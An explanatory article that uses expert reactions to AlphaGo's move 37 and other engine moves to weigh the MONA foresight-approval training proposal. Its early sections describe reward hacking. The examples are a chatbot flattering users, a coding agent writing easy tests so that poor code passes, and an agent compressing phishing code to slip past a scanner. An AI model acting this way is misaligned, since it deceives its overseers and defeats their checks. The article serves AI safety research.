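# Expert misjudgment of superhuman moves in Go and chess as evidence about training on human foresight

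## What does it mean to reward a move for its expected value rather than for the result?

Computer programs play Go and chess better than any human, and some of their strongest moves looked like mistakes to the experts who first saw them. This matters for some AI safety proposals, in which a person would score each of an AI system's actions by how promising it looks, before the outcome is known, and the system would never be rewarded for the result. If experts regularly mistake excellent moves for errors, a system that learns from their scores will miss some of the best actions. Researchers can use Go and chess to find out how much it would miss, because the end of the game shows who won.

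These proposals concern reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts toward the actions that earned more. The program's policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that determines which action it takes in each situation. A step is one action that someone judges or rewards on its own, such as a move in a board game.

### One bit for two hundred moves

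In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The rules leave nothing to chance, and the only reward comes at the end, for a win or a loss (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). A typical game lasts about 150 moves, according to *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced DeepMind's program AlphaGo. A game played on until a computer can score the board takes 250 to 300 moves, according to *Eric Jang* (2026), a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo from scratch.

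In a game of about 200 moves, each player makes about 100 and then learns only whether they won or lost. Working out which of those 100 moves deserve credit or blame is the problem of credit assignment.

The bluntest solution is to give all of them the same share. AlphaGo's designers did this in one stage of its training, with a standard algorithm called REINFORCE. After each game they adjusted the network's weights ρ, for every move in the game, in proportion to

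z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

Here p(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to move a in position s, and z is +1 if the player went on to win and −1 if it lost. The derivative points in the direction that makes the move more likely, and training goes in that direction after a win and in the opposite direction after a loss. Since z is the same for the whole game, a blunder in a won game becomes more likely and a good move in a lost game becomes less likely. Over enough games (AlphaGo's designers used more than a million), these errors cancel and the real differences between moves remain.

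Jang uses an example to show how wasteful it is to reward moves for the result. Two evenly matched copies of a program play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one copy wins 51 to 49 because it happened to find one better move in one game. The program can learn something useful from only that one move out of the 30,000 recorded.

Training language models now raises the same difficulty. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, finds that this training increasingly relies on a reward at the end, and that common methods give every token (a word or piece of a word) the same credit. In a long run of actions that fails, a wrong action on the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) still lists converting final outcomes into reliable credit for single actions as a central challenge.

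### Approval before the consequences

Outcome reward depends on how the game ends, so training has to work out how much credit each move deserves for the result. In foresight approval, a rater, the person whose judgments become the training signal, looks at the position and the move, estimates how useful the move will be, and gives the reward without seeing what follows. Each move gets its own score, so training doesn't have to divide credit among the moves.

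The two signals produce different kinds of error. Suppose a move raises the chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent but looks slack to a strong player. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the move raises the average result from 0 to 0.1, while single games have a standard deviation of about 1. It takes about 400 games with the move before the gain is two standard errors above zero, so a program that learns from results will detect the gain, but slowly. If the program learns instead from a rater who puts the chance of winning after the move at 45 percent, it gets an answer immediately, but the answer has the wrong sign, and more games won't correct it because the rater makes the same error in each one.

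The reason to prefer the rater's guess to the result is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that the designer did not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters its user. In multi-step reward hacking, the high reward depends on two or more steps, none of which would have been enough alone. For example, a coding agent might write the tests for a program and then the program itself. If it writes tests that are correct but very easy, and then a poor program that passes them, training also credits the test-writing step with the reward for passing, so the agent learns to write easy tests. A person who checks the tests for correctness finds nothing wrong.

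The usual remedy for bad behavior is to change the reward, which works only if somebody notices the behavior. Adding a monitor to the training can make matters worse. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending phishing emails. A scanner that looks for malicious code would catch it. But if training penalizes the agent whenever the scanner flags its code, and still rewards it for making money, a capable agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

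They use AlphaGo as a warning. They picture a spotlight on the strategies human experts can understand, and cite AlphaGo as proof that reinforcement learning does not stay inside it. In Go that did no harm, because a strategy that wins is a good strategy. When the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling strategy with a high reward might be a discovery or an exploit, and the people in charge may be unable to tell which.

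### The MONA objective

Their proposal is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks, at each step i, for the action that maximizes

r(i) + the expected sum of r(i+1), r(i+2), …, r(T)

where r(i) is the reward at step i and T is the last step. (Designers often shrink the later terms by a discount factor.) The sum is what lets a reward at the end shape a choice at the beginning. MONA deletes it and puts the rater's forecast in its place:

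rᴵ(i) + rᴬ(i)

The first term is the immediate reward from the task, and the second is the rater's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training adjusts each step using only these two numbers and passes no reward back from later steps, which is the "myopic optimization" in MONA's name. The agent can still carry out long plans, provided that the rater understands the purpose of each step. It gains nothing from setting up an exploit that would raise its reward ten steps later, but it can still gain by misleading the rater about the current step. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking.

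In Go, the immediate reward is zero on every move until the game ends. A Go program trained with MONA would therefore learn almost entirely from its rater's opinion, and a win would reward only the last move.

Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of building the approval, roughly from most to least safe. At the safe end, the rater predicts how the task would go if the rater took over after this action. In a less restrictive version, which they expect to be right in many cases, the rater predicts how useful the action is if the agent itself carries on. These predictions differ greatly in Go, because a move's action value, the expected final result after it, depends on who plays the moves that follow. A sharp invasion might win for a program that reads every variation correctly and lose for the professional who is judging it. Further down the list, the rater hands the prediction to a research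 team or a prediction market, or lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and scores what happened. Go's rules are a perfect simulator, so a rater who let the program play the game out before giving a score would be rewarding the outcome. The approval must therefore not depend on the observed consequences of the action.

Poor approval can lower performance even when it causes no hacking. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used one of the original test environments, a small grid on which an agent should push a box into a hole, and replaced the ideal approval with approval from a learned model. The agent did the intended task in 11.9 percent of runs, compared with 99.9 percent with ideal approval. Some of that gap is probably due to less training, since Heath's runs lasted at most about 3,000 steps and the original ones about a million.

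Process supervision also has a person or a model score each step, typically each line of a mathematical argument, instead of only the final answer. It differs from MONA in that standard training adds up the scores over the whole episode, so a step also earns credit for the high scores it makes possible later. A Go program trained this way could learn to steer toward positions in which its rater overrates everything. MONA's protection depends both on the kind of feedback and on not passing rewards back to earlier steps. In their main comparison, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods identical step rewards and varied only whether training passed them back.

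MONA's developers write that AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the move's foresight surprised humans. This is a judgment, and none of their experiments involves Go. They do think MONA could produce play well beyond the human level, because choosing the best-rated action at every step improves on merely imitating an expert. They did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, whose hacks people could probably still detect and patch, but wanted it studied in advance for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

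### Which parts of AlphaGo learned from results

AlphaGo is more useful as evidence than a program built on results alone because it is a mixed case. Dean calls its components fairly standard. The table covers the version that Silver and colleagues described, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015.

| Part | What it learned from | Learned from results? | Job during a match |
|---|---|---|---|
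| Imitation policy | About 30 million positions from games between strong human players | No | Suggests moves to examine |
| Fast policy | 8 million positions from human games | No | Plays simulated games to the end |
| Self-play policy | Wins and losses against earlier versions of itself | Yes | None |
| Value network | The winners of 30 million games that the self-play policy played against itself | Yes | Estimates the chance of winning from a position |
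| Tree search | Nothing; it runs afresh for each move | No | Chooses the move |

In self-play, a program plays against itself and learns from who won. The self-play policy started as an exact copy of the imitation policy, and after training on results it won more than 80 percent of the games between them. Silver and colleagues still used the weaker imitation policy in the search, where it performed better. They write that this was presumably because humans consider a more varied set of promising moves.

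The search runs through thousands of possible continuations from the current position. At each step it follows the move with the highest total of average score so far plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves to which the imitation policy gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the search revisits them. At the end of each continuation, the search combines the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game, and averages this number into the score of every move on the path. AlphaGo then plays the move that the search visited most. A move that hardly any human would choose gets only a small bonus, so AlphaGo will play it only if the value network and the simulated games keep giving it high scores. AlphaGo presumably chose move 37 this way, since the imitation policy gave it a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

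AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped the human games and learned from self-play alone, and AlphaZero (2018) applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In this style of training, the search finds a better choice than the policy's first guess for each position, and the policy learns to predict that choice. Jang points out that this replaces spreading wins and losses over the policy's moves. Every move gets its own target, much as it would from a rater. But the search relies on a value network trained to predict who wins, so game results still influence each target. A signal for every move can therefore still be a form of outcome reward, and foresight approval differs in the source of the judgment.

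### Why games make a good test

Winning at chess has an exact definition. Farquhar and colleagues contrast it with the video game StarCraft, where people tacitly expect limits that the rules leave out, such as a cap on actions per minute, and with conversation or general computer use, where it is hard to write down a reward that matches what anyone wants. In those open tasks, when a rater dislikes a step that scores well on the outcome measure, the rater may have missed something good or the measure may have rewarded something bad. Only the first can happen in Go. Farquhar and colleagues write that Move 37 could turn out to be very good "because the reward in Go is perfectly specified." Games can therefore show how much performance is lost by rewarding moves that humans approve of in advance, but not how much harm this prevents, since a Go program that wins by the rules has done exactly what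 its designers asked.

The result of one game is weak evidence about any single move, because strong players often win despite bad moves. Every Go position has a definite value under perfect play, but nobody can search the whole tree of possible games to find it, since the tree has roughly 10³⁶⁰ nodes by Dean's count. Researchers who want to know whether an expert misjudged a move instead use an engine, a game-playing program that evaluates moves, such as KataGo in Go or Stockfish in chess. The engine's evaluation is an estimate based on the assumption that players about as strong as the engine will play the rest of the game.

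## What did experts say about AlphaGo's move 37, and how is the move judged now?

AlphaGo played move 37 on March 10, 2016, near the end of the first hour of its second game against Lee Sedol in Seoul. Lee had won 18 world championships, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). He had lost the first game the day before, and he resigned this one after move 211. Most accounts of move 37 mix what people said in the first few seconds, what they said after thinking about it, and what they said after AlphaGo had won, though only the first two can be evidence about human foresight.

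### Where the stone went

Lee, playing White, had just put a stone on Q11 (column Q, row 11), on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, to claim that side of the board. AlphaGo answered at P10, diagonally next to Lee's stone and one line closer to the center.

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a move that presses on an opponent's stone from above. The opponent can respond by crawling along underneath, which gives them territory along the edge and gives the other player a row of stones facing the center.

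The usual objection to a shoulder hit on the fifth line is that it gives the opponent too much territory. A row of stones on the third line encloses two rows of points against the edge, while a row on the fourth line encloses three. A shoulder hit against a third-line stone is familiar, but one against a fourth-line stone gives the opponent 50% more territory along the edge. This matters because the outer three lines contain 192 of the board's 361 points. In return, the attacker gets influence, the effect of stones on the area around them, which nobody can count exactly. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo*, an article for Go players, explains that people usually avoid exchanges that "pay a definite price for uncertain profit."

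*Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written while AlphaGo led the match 2–0, describes how the move looked to someone watching live. At first, it looked to the blogger like a beginner's move that would let White play Q10 and firm up the whole right side. Lee instead felt he had to protect the upper part of the board, and replied at P11. AlphaGo added one more stone in the area and then went to fight in the lower left.

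At move 63, AlphaGo took Q10, the point on the right side that the blogger had expected White to occupy. At move 69 it played P7, which Michael Redmond, the professional on the English broadcast, had named as the more normal choice at move 37. By the end of the game, Lee's border on the right side ran along the second line, two lines below the stone that AlphaGo had hit at move 37.

Move 37, a shoulder hit, also helped an unusual earlier move. At move 15, AlphaGo had played a peep, a threat to cut two enemy stones apart, in the lower right. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, explained that professionals usually save this peep for much later and never play it without first extending along the bottom. Kierulf, who founded the Go software company Smart Go, thought that AlphaGo's move 29 and then the shoulder hit made the early peep work, and noted that Black ended up with 10 points of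 territory there.

### The first seconds

Redmond, who holds 9 dan, the highest professional rank, hosted the English broadcast with Chris Garlock, the managing editor of the American Go E-Journal. They had good reason to suspect a mistake in relaying the move, because Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead programmers, read the program's choices off a monitor and placed the stones by hand, according to RealKM. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* reports that Redmond took the move for a transmission error. He placed the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else. Inverse, in a review of the later documentary about the match, also reports that the announcers suspected an error by Huang.

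The best-known reaction, "I thought it was a mistake," almost certainly came from Garlock, though later retellings often attribute it to Redmond. A reporter who was in Seoul that day wrote that one commentator, "himself a very talented Go player," called the move very surprising, and that the other then chuckled and said he had thought it was a mistake. The description of the first speaker fits Redmond, who was the professional of the pair. A machine-made transcript of the documentary, posted on the site Coconote, has the two remarks in the same order but doesn't name the speakers.

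If Redmond had said it, the quotation would be a top professional's verdict that AlphaGo had chosen badly. It was probably a host's remark that somebody had put the stone in the wrong place. The remark is still some evidence of how unlikely the move looked, since people don't usually suspect a slip when a stone lands where they expected it. But a rater in a training run knows that the agent intended the action, and would have to judge whether it was good.

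### Mistake, strange or good

Once it was clear that AlphaGo had really played at P10, the commentators mostly declined to say whether the move was good. In the documentary, one says that players don't normally make a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Someone calls the move original and exciting, the kind of thing people play Go for. Another admits they don't know whether it is good or bad.

The harshest first verdict seems to have come from Fan Hui, who had advised AlphaGo's developers since losing to the program the previous October. In the documentary, a speaker who is evidently Fan says humans would never play the move because it's "just bad," though he can't say why. He says he changed his mind the longer he looked, wondering whether a move that was bad for a human might not be bad for AlphaGo. He came to see it as joining all the earlier black stones into a network.

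Fan told the reporter much the same story after the game. He said he found the move odd at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board. No recording confirms that he understood the move so quickly, and he gave this account when he already knew that AlphaGo had won. He was also better prepared than anyone else watching, because he had played the program repeatedly for five months.

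In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, another user reported having seen comments that Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, and others had laughed at a move and called it the level of a 4- or 5-dan professional. The user wasn't sure that the move was move 37. The story is hearsay, and even if it is true, it describes condescension toward a professional-looking move rather than a belief that AlphaGo had blundered. A different user in the thread guessed that Takemiya, a 9-dan professional who had pressed opponents down from as high as the sixth line, would have approved of the move.

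Lee himself said nothing, and accounts of what he did differ. The reporter wrote that Lee stood up and left the room after the move, and one of the commentators guessed that he had gone to wash his face. In the documentary, Lee has already gone out to smoke when AlphaGo plays the move, and a commentator mentions his break before the stone is placed. The popular story that Lee left the table because of the move is therefore probably wrong.

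Lee thought for a long time after he returned from his break. The documentary gives the time as more than 12 minutes, when one or two would be normal, the reporter gives nearly 15, and *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* gives over 15 of the 95 minutes Lee had left. His clock ran during the break, which may account for some of the difference. Lee later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, and that this move showed it was creative. Whatever he thought of the move during the game, he did not treat it as a blunder to punish with the obvious reply.

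### The figure of 1 in 10,000

After hearing commentators agree that no human would have chosen move 37, one of AlphaGo's developers checked the program's estimate of the probability that a human would play it. He says in the documentary that the estimate was 1 in 10,000.

This number is the chance that a player would select the move. Fan describes it this way in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, and so does *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, a research article on how people learn from algorithms. People often repeat the number as if it were AlphaGo's chance of winning, or the chance that the move would work. Google DeepMind's own page contributes to the error by giving the move "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used," without saying by whom. AlphaGo's search chose the move despite this low probability.

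Even on the correct reading, the 1 in 10,000 figure is rough. The imitation policy learned from online games between players whom the server ranked at 6 to 9 dan, most of them strong amateurs, and it had no special knowledge of what Lee or Redmond might play. A network also can't learn the frequency of such a rare choice very exactly, so the figure supports about as much as "almost never". Google DeepMind gives the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win of the match, so at least one human could find a move with odds that low.

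Being unlikely to play a move is also different from thinking it is bad, and the two cause separate problems for a program that learns from a rater. An agent that picked its moves straight from the imitation policy would try P10 about once in 10,000 visits to this position, and no rater could approve or reject the move until it did. The 1 in 10,000 figure doesn't measure what the rater would then think of the move. The evidence for that is the testimony above.

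KataGo's main developer reports that a recent version of its network, which learned from self-play, gives move 37 a probability of roughly 25 percent before any search. That is 2,500 times AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play it. The two numbers measure different things, since KataGo's network predicts what a very strong program would choose. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that only a huge calculation could find the move.

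### Later verdicts

In September 2016 DeepMind published a long commentary on the match by Fan, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, another 9-dan professional. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*, reported that the commentary covered the five games and three more that AlphaGo had played against itself, and included the program's assessments from during play. Fan said that all three had found AlphaGo's ideas "both exciting and inspiring." If Gu Li did laugh in March, he had changed his mind by the autumn. But the praise was for AlphaGo's play as a whole, and all three men knew the results.

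Move 37 is the move that became famous outside Go, but players have never treated it as the only remarkable one in the game. When Redmond and Garlock reviewed the game in the video *AlphaGo to Zero* (2020), viewers' comments were mostly about other moves, including the early peep, the fight in the lower left and AlphaGo's move 81. One viewer recalled the professional Kim Myungwan saying during the match that if AlphaGo knew move 81 was working, Lee had no chance. Another remembered a Korean commentator saying that if it was a good move, the program was stronger than he was.

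Engine analysis is the most useful check on these opinions, because engines are much stronger than any of these people and aren't influenced by the occasion. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzed the game with KataGo, which would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. KataGo's developer adds that the evaluation hardly changes over move 37 and the next few moves, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options that were about equally good.

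Move 37 was one of several very good moves available, so the experts who called it bad were wrong, as are the people who say no other move was as good.

### Did it win the game?

DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis has long maintained that move 37 decided the game. In the text for Google Arts & Culture, he called it the critical move. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), written for the match's tenth anniversary, calls it decisive and says the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. The stone did end up well placed, but that doesn't show that the game would have gone differently without it, and Hassabis is not a neutral judge.

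Accounts from the time are less dramatic. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* states that P10 did not win the game and cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterward. The professional An Younggil called the move "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" and Lee's answer "exquisite," and thought that control changed hands several times before the endgame. According to a viewer's comment under Redmond's review, the first move Lee regretted when he went over the game was move 48, in the lower left.

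These human accounts are hard to weigh because the same people could not reliably tell who was winning. Hassabis said AlphaGo was confident from about the midway point, when the professional commentators still had no idea which player led. Lee said afterward that he had never felt ahead.

KataGo's evaluation stayed flat across move 37, as it should for a strong move. The value of a position already assumes that the player will find the best move, so an accurate evaluation changes only when a player makes a mistake. The flat line therefore doesn't mean that the move achieved nothing. To measure what the move was worth, one has to compare it with the next best choice. Going by the developer's remark about equally good alternatives, AlphaGo would have lost very little by playing one of them instead of P10.

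The move may have hurt Lee more by using up his time. He spent roughly a sixth of his remaining time on his reply. Late in the game he was down to byo-yomi, the overtime in which a player must make each move within a minute, and Motherboard reported that the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk thought he made some mistakes there. Saving a quarter of an hour earlier might have helped. But a baffling bad move can also use up an opponent's time, so the time Lee spent is no evidence of whether the experts had misjudged the move's quality.

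### Could an overseer have seen it coming?

Farquhar and colleagues write that move 37 first looked like a blunder and baffled top players, and that people understood its brilliance after the game. They add that "a human overseer could not have predicted how advantageous that move was."

There is good evidence that the move baffled experts, but less evidence that they thought it was a blunder. The broadcasters suspected a slip, and Fan, the only professional on record as calling the move bad, retracted that judgment. It is also doubtful that experts recognized the move's value only after the game. By his own account, Fan understood the move hours before the game ended, and some commentators called it exciting during the game. If Fan is right about those ten seconds, the claim that no overseer could have predicted the move's value is false as stated. If hindsight improved his memory, there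 is no record of an expert seeing the move's value in advance, but that is far from showing that none could.

It is also unclear what the overseer would have needed to predict. If several moves were about equally good, P10 had little advantage to foresee. MONA only requires the rater to score good moves above worse ones. If P7 was one of the good alternatives, a rater who scored P10 equal to it would have missed the move's originality without harming AlphaGo's play. Scoring P10 as a beginner's error would have trained AlphaGo away from a sound move, and the harm would depend on what it played instead.

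None of the people watching judged the move under the conditions a MONA rater would have, either. Redmond had to talk on air within seconds. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to take as long as a research project. They would also let the agent argue for its action before the rater scores it, although this makes it easier for the agent to mislead the rater. AlphaGo could not have argued in words, but its developers could have shown a rater the continuations it had examined. Nobody tried anything like this with move 37 before the result was known, so the reactions to it are evidence only about quick, unaided judgment.

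Familiarity with AlphaGo may have mattered more than playing strength in judging this move. Redmond, who held the top professional rank, thought the stone was in the wrong place. Fan held only 2 dan but, by his own account, saw the move's merit within ten seconds. He had been losing to AlphaGo for months, and in that time his world ranking had risen from 633rd to somewhere in the 300s.

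## When experts call a program's Go move a mistake, how often are they right?

Move 37 became famous because experts doubted it and turned out to be wrong. Experts get little attention when they correctly call a move bad, so the well-known cases are a biased sample and make human judgment look worse than it is. AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol and its games against itself contain many other moves that experts disliked, and some of them were errors.

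### The lost group in game 5

In the fifth game, AlphaGo, playing White, lost a group of stones in an early fight. Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that the program had made a bad mistake because it did not know a standard tactic. After AlphaGo won, however, Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) described an early move that looked like a mistake "but could have been a creative and effective new move." On the same page, Redmond identified the apparent mistake as move 48.

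In *Game 5*, part of DeepMind's commentary on AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Fan Hui placed the program's mistake at move 58. He wrote that by move 57 many live commentators had found a serious problem for Lee, because AlphaGo could connect its stones. AlphaGo instead played elsewhere in the fight, Lee answered, and AlphaGo's group died. Fan called the choice foolish for anyone looking for the best move, and thought AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game. But when he looked up the program's estimates, its chance of winning had barely changed, and he didn't think it was behind. The dead stones had changed the left side enough for move 60 to work, an attack at the bottom that Lee could have refuted earlier. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 56 percent at move 26 to above 70 percent by move 68.

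The steady estimate is weak evidence that move 58 was sound. The program that chose the move also made the estimate, and it could have misread the fight both times. Move 60 is better evidence, because Fan could check on the board that the attack worked. The experts were probably right that AlphaGo had passed up a better move, but anyone who thought move 58 lost the game was wrong.

Lee may have been one of them. Fan believed that Lee's unexpected gains on the left made him too cautious at move 79, perhaps the move Lee regretted most in the match. A rater can make the same kind of error by spotting a real mistake and penalizing it far too heavily.

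### Move 78

Two days earlier, Lee had won the fourth game from a losing position. AlphaGo was ahead by roughly ten points, according to *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo*, an article by the Go teaching site Go Magic. At move 78 Lee played a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones, in an area that looked sealed off. Redmond called the move brilliant and said it enabled Lee to win. Commentators also identified AlphaGo's reply, move 79, as a mistake.

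The commentators were right that AlphaGo's reply was a mistake. Hassabis confirmed on Twitter that AlphaGo had gone wrong at move 79, and said its value network still gave it about a 70 percent chance of winning at that point. That estimate collapsed only around move 87, so anyone who had used it to check the commentators would have concluded for about eight moves that they were wrong. AlphaGo then made a series of elementary errors before it resigned. Hassabis told reporters that the loss would help his team find the program's weaknesses (Fortune, 2016).

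The praise for move 78 has held up less well. Go Magic reports that analysis with today's much stronger programs shows the move should not have worked and Black was still comfortably ahead after it. The article doesn't name an engine or give figures, so it's hard to say how far ahead Black was.

If that is right, experts overrated Lee's move, whereas they had underrated move 37. But a move's action value depends on who plays the moves that follow. A modern engine would presumably have found the refutation, but AlphaGo didn't. Lee was already losing, and a losing player's best choice may be an unsound move that is hard to answer. So Redmond was right that the move enabled Lee to win, even if a perfect opponent would have punished it.

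### Moves that gave away points

Critics also faulted AlphaGo for giving up territory in the endgame when it was ahead. In Go, a half-point win counts as much as a fifty-point win, and AlphaGo learned to maximize its chance of winning. Go Magic describes it as choosing secure paths over larger gains.

Suppose White leads by ten points and has two candidate moves. The first keeps the whole lead but leaves a 3 percent chance of losing a large group and the game. The second gives up four points and cuts the risk to 1 percent. A professional who counts territory will call the second move a four-point mistake. The count is correct, but the second move wins more often. Telling raters to estimate the chance of winning instead of the margin would fix this problem, even if they read the board no better than before.

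Some loose moves waste points without making the win safer. When five moves are all almost certain to win, training on wins does little to make a program choose the best one. KataGo's search also takes the expected margin into account, so an expert who calls one of its moves loose is more likely to have found a real loss of points.

### AlphaGo against itself

Fan, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang also studied games in which AlphaGo played both sides. In *Game 3*, Fan recorded how their opinions changed as they analyzed one of these games, in which each side took one to two minutes per move. The table lists moves that looked wrong to them, or that Fan expected to look wrong to other professionals.

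| Move | Why it looked wrong | Verdict after analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Black 13 | Too soft | Acceptable |
| White 20 | Broke with convention so sharply that readers might suspect a misprint | No definite conclusion |
| White 28 | Too aggressive | Strong; Black had no good answer |
| White 34 | Left a spot that professionals treat as urgent | Undecided; Zhou said he would have played the usual move |
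| White 126 | Gave up territory | A mistake |
| White 136 | Seemed to give away points | Sound |

Analysis confirmed one of these six doubts, dispelled three and left two open. These results can't be used to estimate how often professionals are right, because Fan chose moves that were interesting to write about. The same three people also reached the verdicts, with help from AlphaGo's own estimates rather than an independent engine.

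The small team spent several hours on move 136. They first worked out a reason for it, but Zhou then found a forcing move for Black that refuted their explanation by killing three white stones. Finally they saw that White came out ahead even without those stones, and they approved the move by the end of the day. A rater with a minute to decide would probably have scored it as an error. Farquhar and colleagues' proposal allows for that much deliberation, but training a program on many games would be hard at several hours per move.

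AlphaGo estimated Black's chance of winning at 56 percent after move 106 and 53 percent after move 133, so White had no lead to protect by playing safe at move 126. Fan suggested that the program tended to choose clear variations, but still called the move a mistake.

The experts' judgment of the whole position differed even more from the program's. By about move 83, Gu and Zhou considered the game "totally one-sided" in White's favor, while AlphaGo gave White a 51.5 percent chance. When Fan told them, they said that in professional games, too, a player who feels sure of a huge advantage often loses it after a few soft moves. Black took the lead later in the game before White won, so the result doesn't show who was right at move 83. A rater who is too optimistic about a position can still rank its moves correctly if the optimism raises every move's score by the same amount.

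### Checking commentators with engines

Researchers could measure how often experts are right by showing professionals a random sample of a program's moves, recording their objections before play continues, and then checking each objection with a stronger engine. No study of this kind seems to have been published. Amateurs on the forum Life in 19x19 have used engines to check what professionals wrote, but about games between people.

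In *Verdict on AI verdicts on old pros*, Uberdude tested a position from the writings of Kageyama, a professional. Kageyama had written that the only move was to capture some stones with a net, a loose enclosure, and had dismissed a more ambitious alternative. The engine Leela Zero gave the dismissed move a 48.8 percent chance of winning and the net 37.9 percent. Another engine, Elf, gave them 50.3 and 35 percent, but rated a third move slightly higher than both.

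Leela Zero first scored the net at 42.3 percent, after examining it nine times. It had examined the net so little because a program built to play good moves soon stops examining the ones that look bad. When Uberdude made it examine the net about 100,000 times, the score fell to 37.9 percent. Bill Spight, another forum member, pointed out that further examination might just as well have raised the score. Anyone who uses an engine to grade experts has to make it examine the expert's move about as thoroughly as its own, or it may reject the expert's move after too little analysis.

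Members of the other thread, *Reviewing Lee Sedol's commented games with KataGo* (cited here as Fairbairn and Kirby), compared Lee's published comments on his own games with the engine's evaluations. One member noted that Lee had felt the flow of a game was unfavorable to White when KataGo rated the position about even. Lee might have meant only that he wasn't getting the kind of game he liked, which could be true in an even position. Another member found that both players in this game, Lee Sedol and Lee Changho, played almost without error through the opening and early middle game. But nearly every move from 150 to 181 lost points, and Lee Changho won despite a final error that lost 12.1 points.

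The two threads show that professionals can be wrong about the moves they explain with the most confidence. But the threads don't give an error rate, and a rate for comments on human games wouldn't apply to an engine's moves, because people make many more mistakes for a commentator to find than engines do.

### Why the same expert becomes a worse guide

Suppose an expert objects to 80 percent of real errors and, by mistake, to 5 percent of good moves. These numbers are invented, but they describe someone who judges moves well. If a share e of the program's moves are errors, the share of the expert's objections that are right is

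0.8e / (0.8e + 0.05(1 − e))

Here is what happens over 1,000 moves by a weaker program and by a stronger one.

| | Weaker program | Stronger program |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 (10%) | 10 (1%) |
| Errors the expert objects to | 80 | 8 |
| Good moves the expert objects to | 45 | 49.5 |
| Objections that are right | 64% | 14% |

The expert's skill is the same in both columns. The stronger program makes fewer errors, but the number of good moves that look wrong to the expert hardly changes. With these numbers, the expert's objections are wrong more often than right once the program's error rate falls below about 6 percent.

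The real decline is probably steeper. As a program improves, its remaining errors are likely to be subtle, and more of its good moves will be unfamiliar. If the expert now catches only 40 percent of errors and objects to 10 percent of good moves, then at a 1 percent error rate, 4 percent of the objections are right.

This matters for foresight approval because the program is supposed to improve during training. At first the rater's objections mostly steer it away from bad moves, but once it has improved, objections based on the same standards mostly steer it away from good ones. The number of objections doesn't measure how much strength the program loses, since avoiding one blunder can matter more than making fifty slightly inferior choices.

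The expert can also become more selective. Suppose the expert objects only when nearly certain, and so catches half of the errors but flags only 0.1 percent of the good moves. Even if only 1 percent of the program's moves are errors, 83 percent of these objections are right. A professional might be that selective when judging that a large group is about to die, but is unlikely to be when judging that a shoulder hit concedes too much territory.

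### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

A match in July 2026 gives some idea of the gap between the best human player and an engine. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, so he began each game with two black stones on the board. He lost the first game and won the next two.

Other conditions also favored Shin. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. The organizers wanted the handicap and the extra time to give both sides a roughly equal chance, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

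People disagree about how much two stones are worth. Lantz, in *go lives*, calls them only a slight advantage, about the same as one extra move. But 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Korean news agency Yonhap, gives Shin an 18.5-point lead and a 99 percent chance of winning at the start of the third game. The 99 percent figure makes sense only if a player about as strong as KataGo takes over Shin's stones. In practice games, Shin had beaten the program with three stones but never with two. Many people in the Go world thought even one win would be a success.

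In the first game, KataGo's second stone, move 3, took Shin completely by surprise. He said that two moves had made all his preparation useless and that he had wanted to ask for a restart. The Guangzhou paper found no mistake in his opening, but his lead shrank steadily. At move 90 he made a slight error, which KataGo exploited immediately, and he later lost a large group and resigned. Shin blamed the shock for unsettling him throughout the game.

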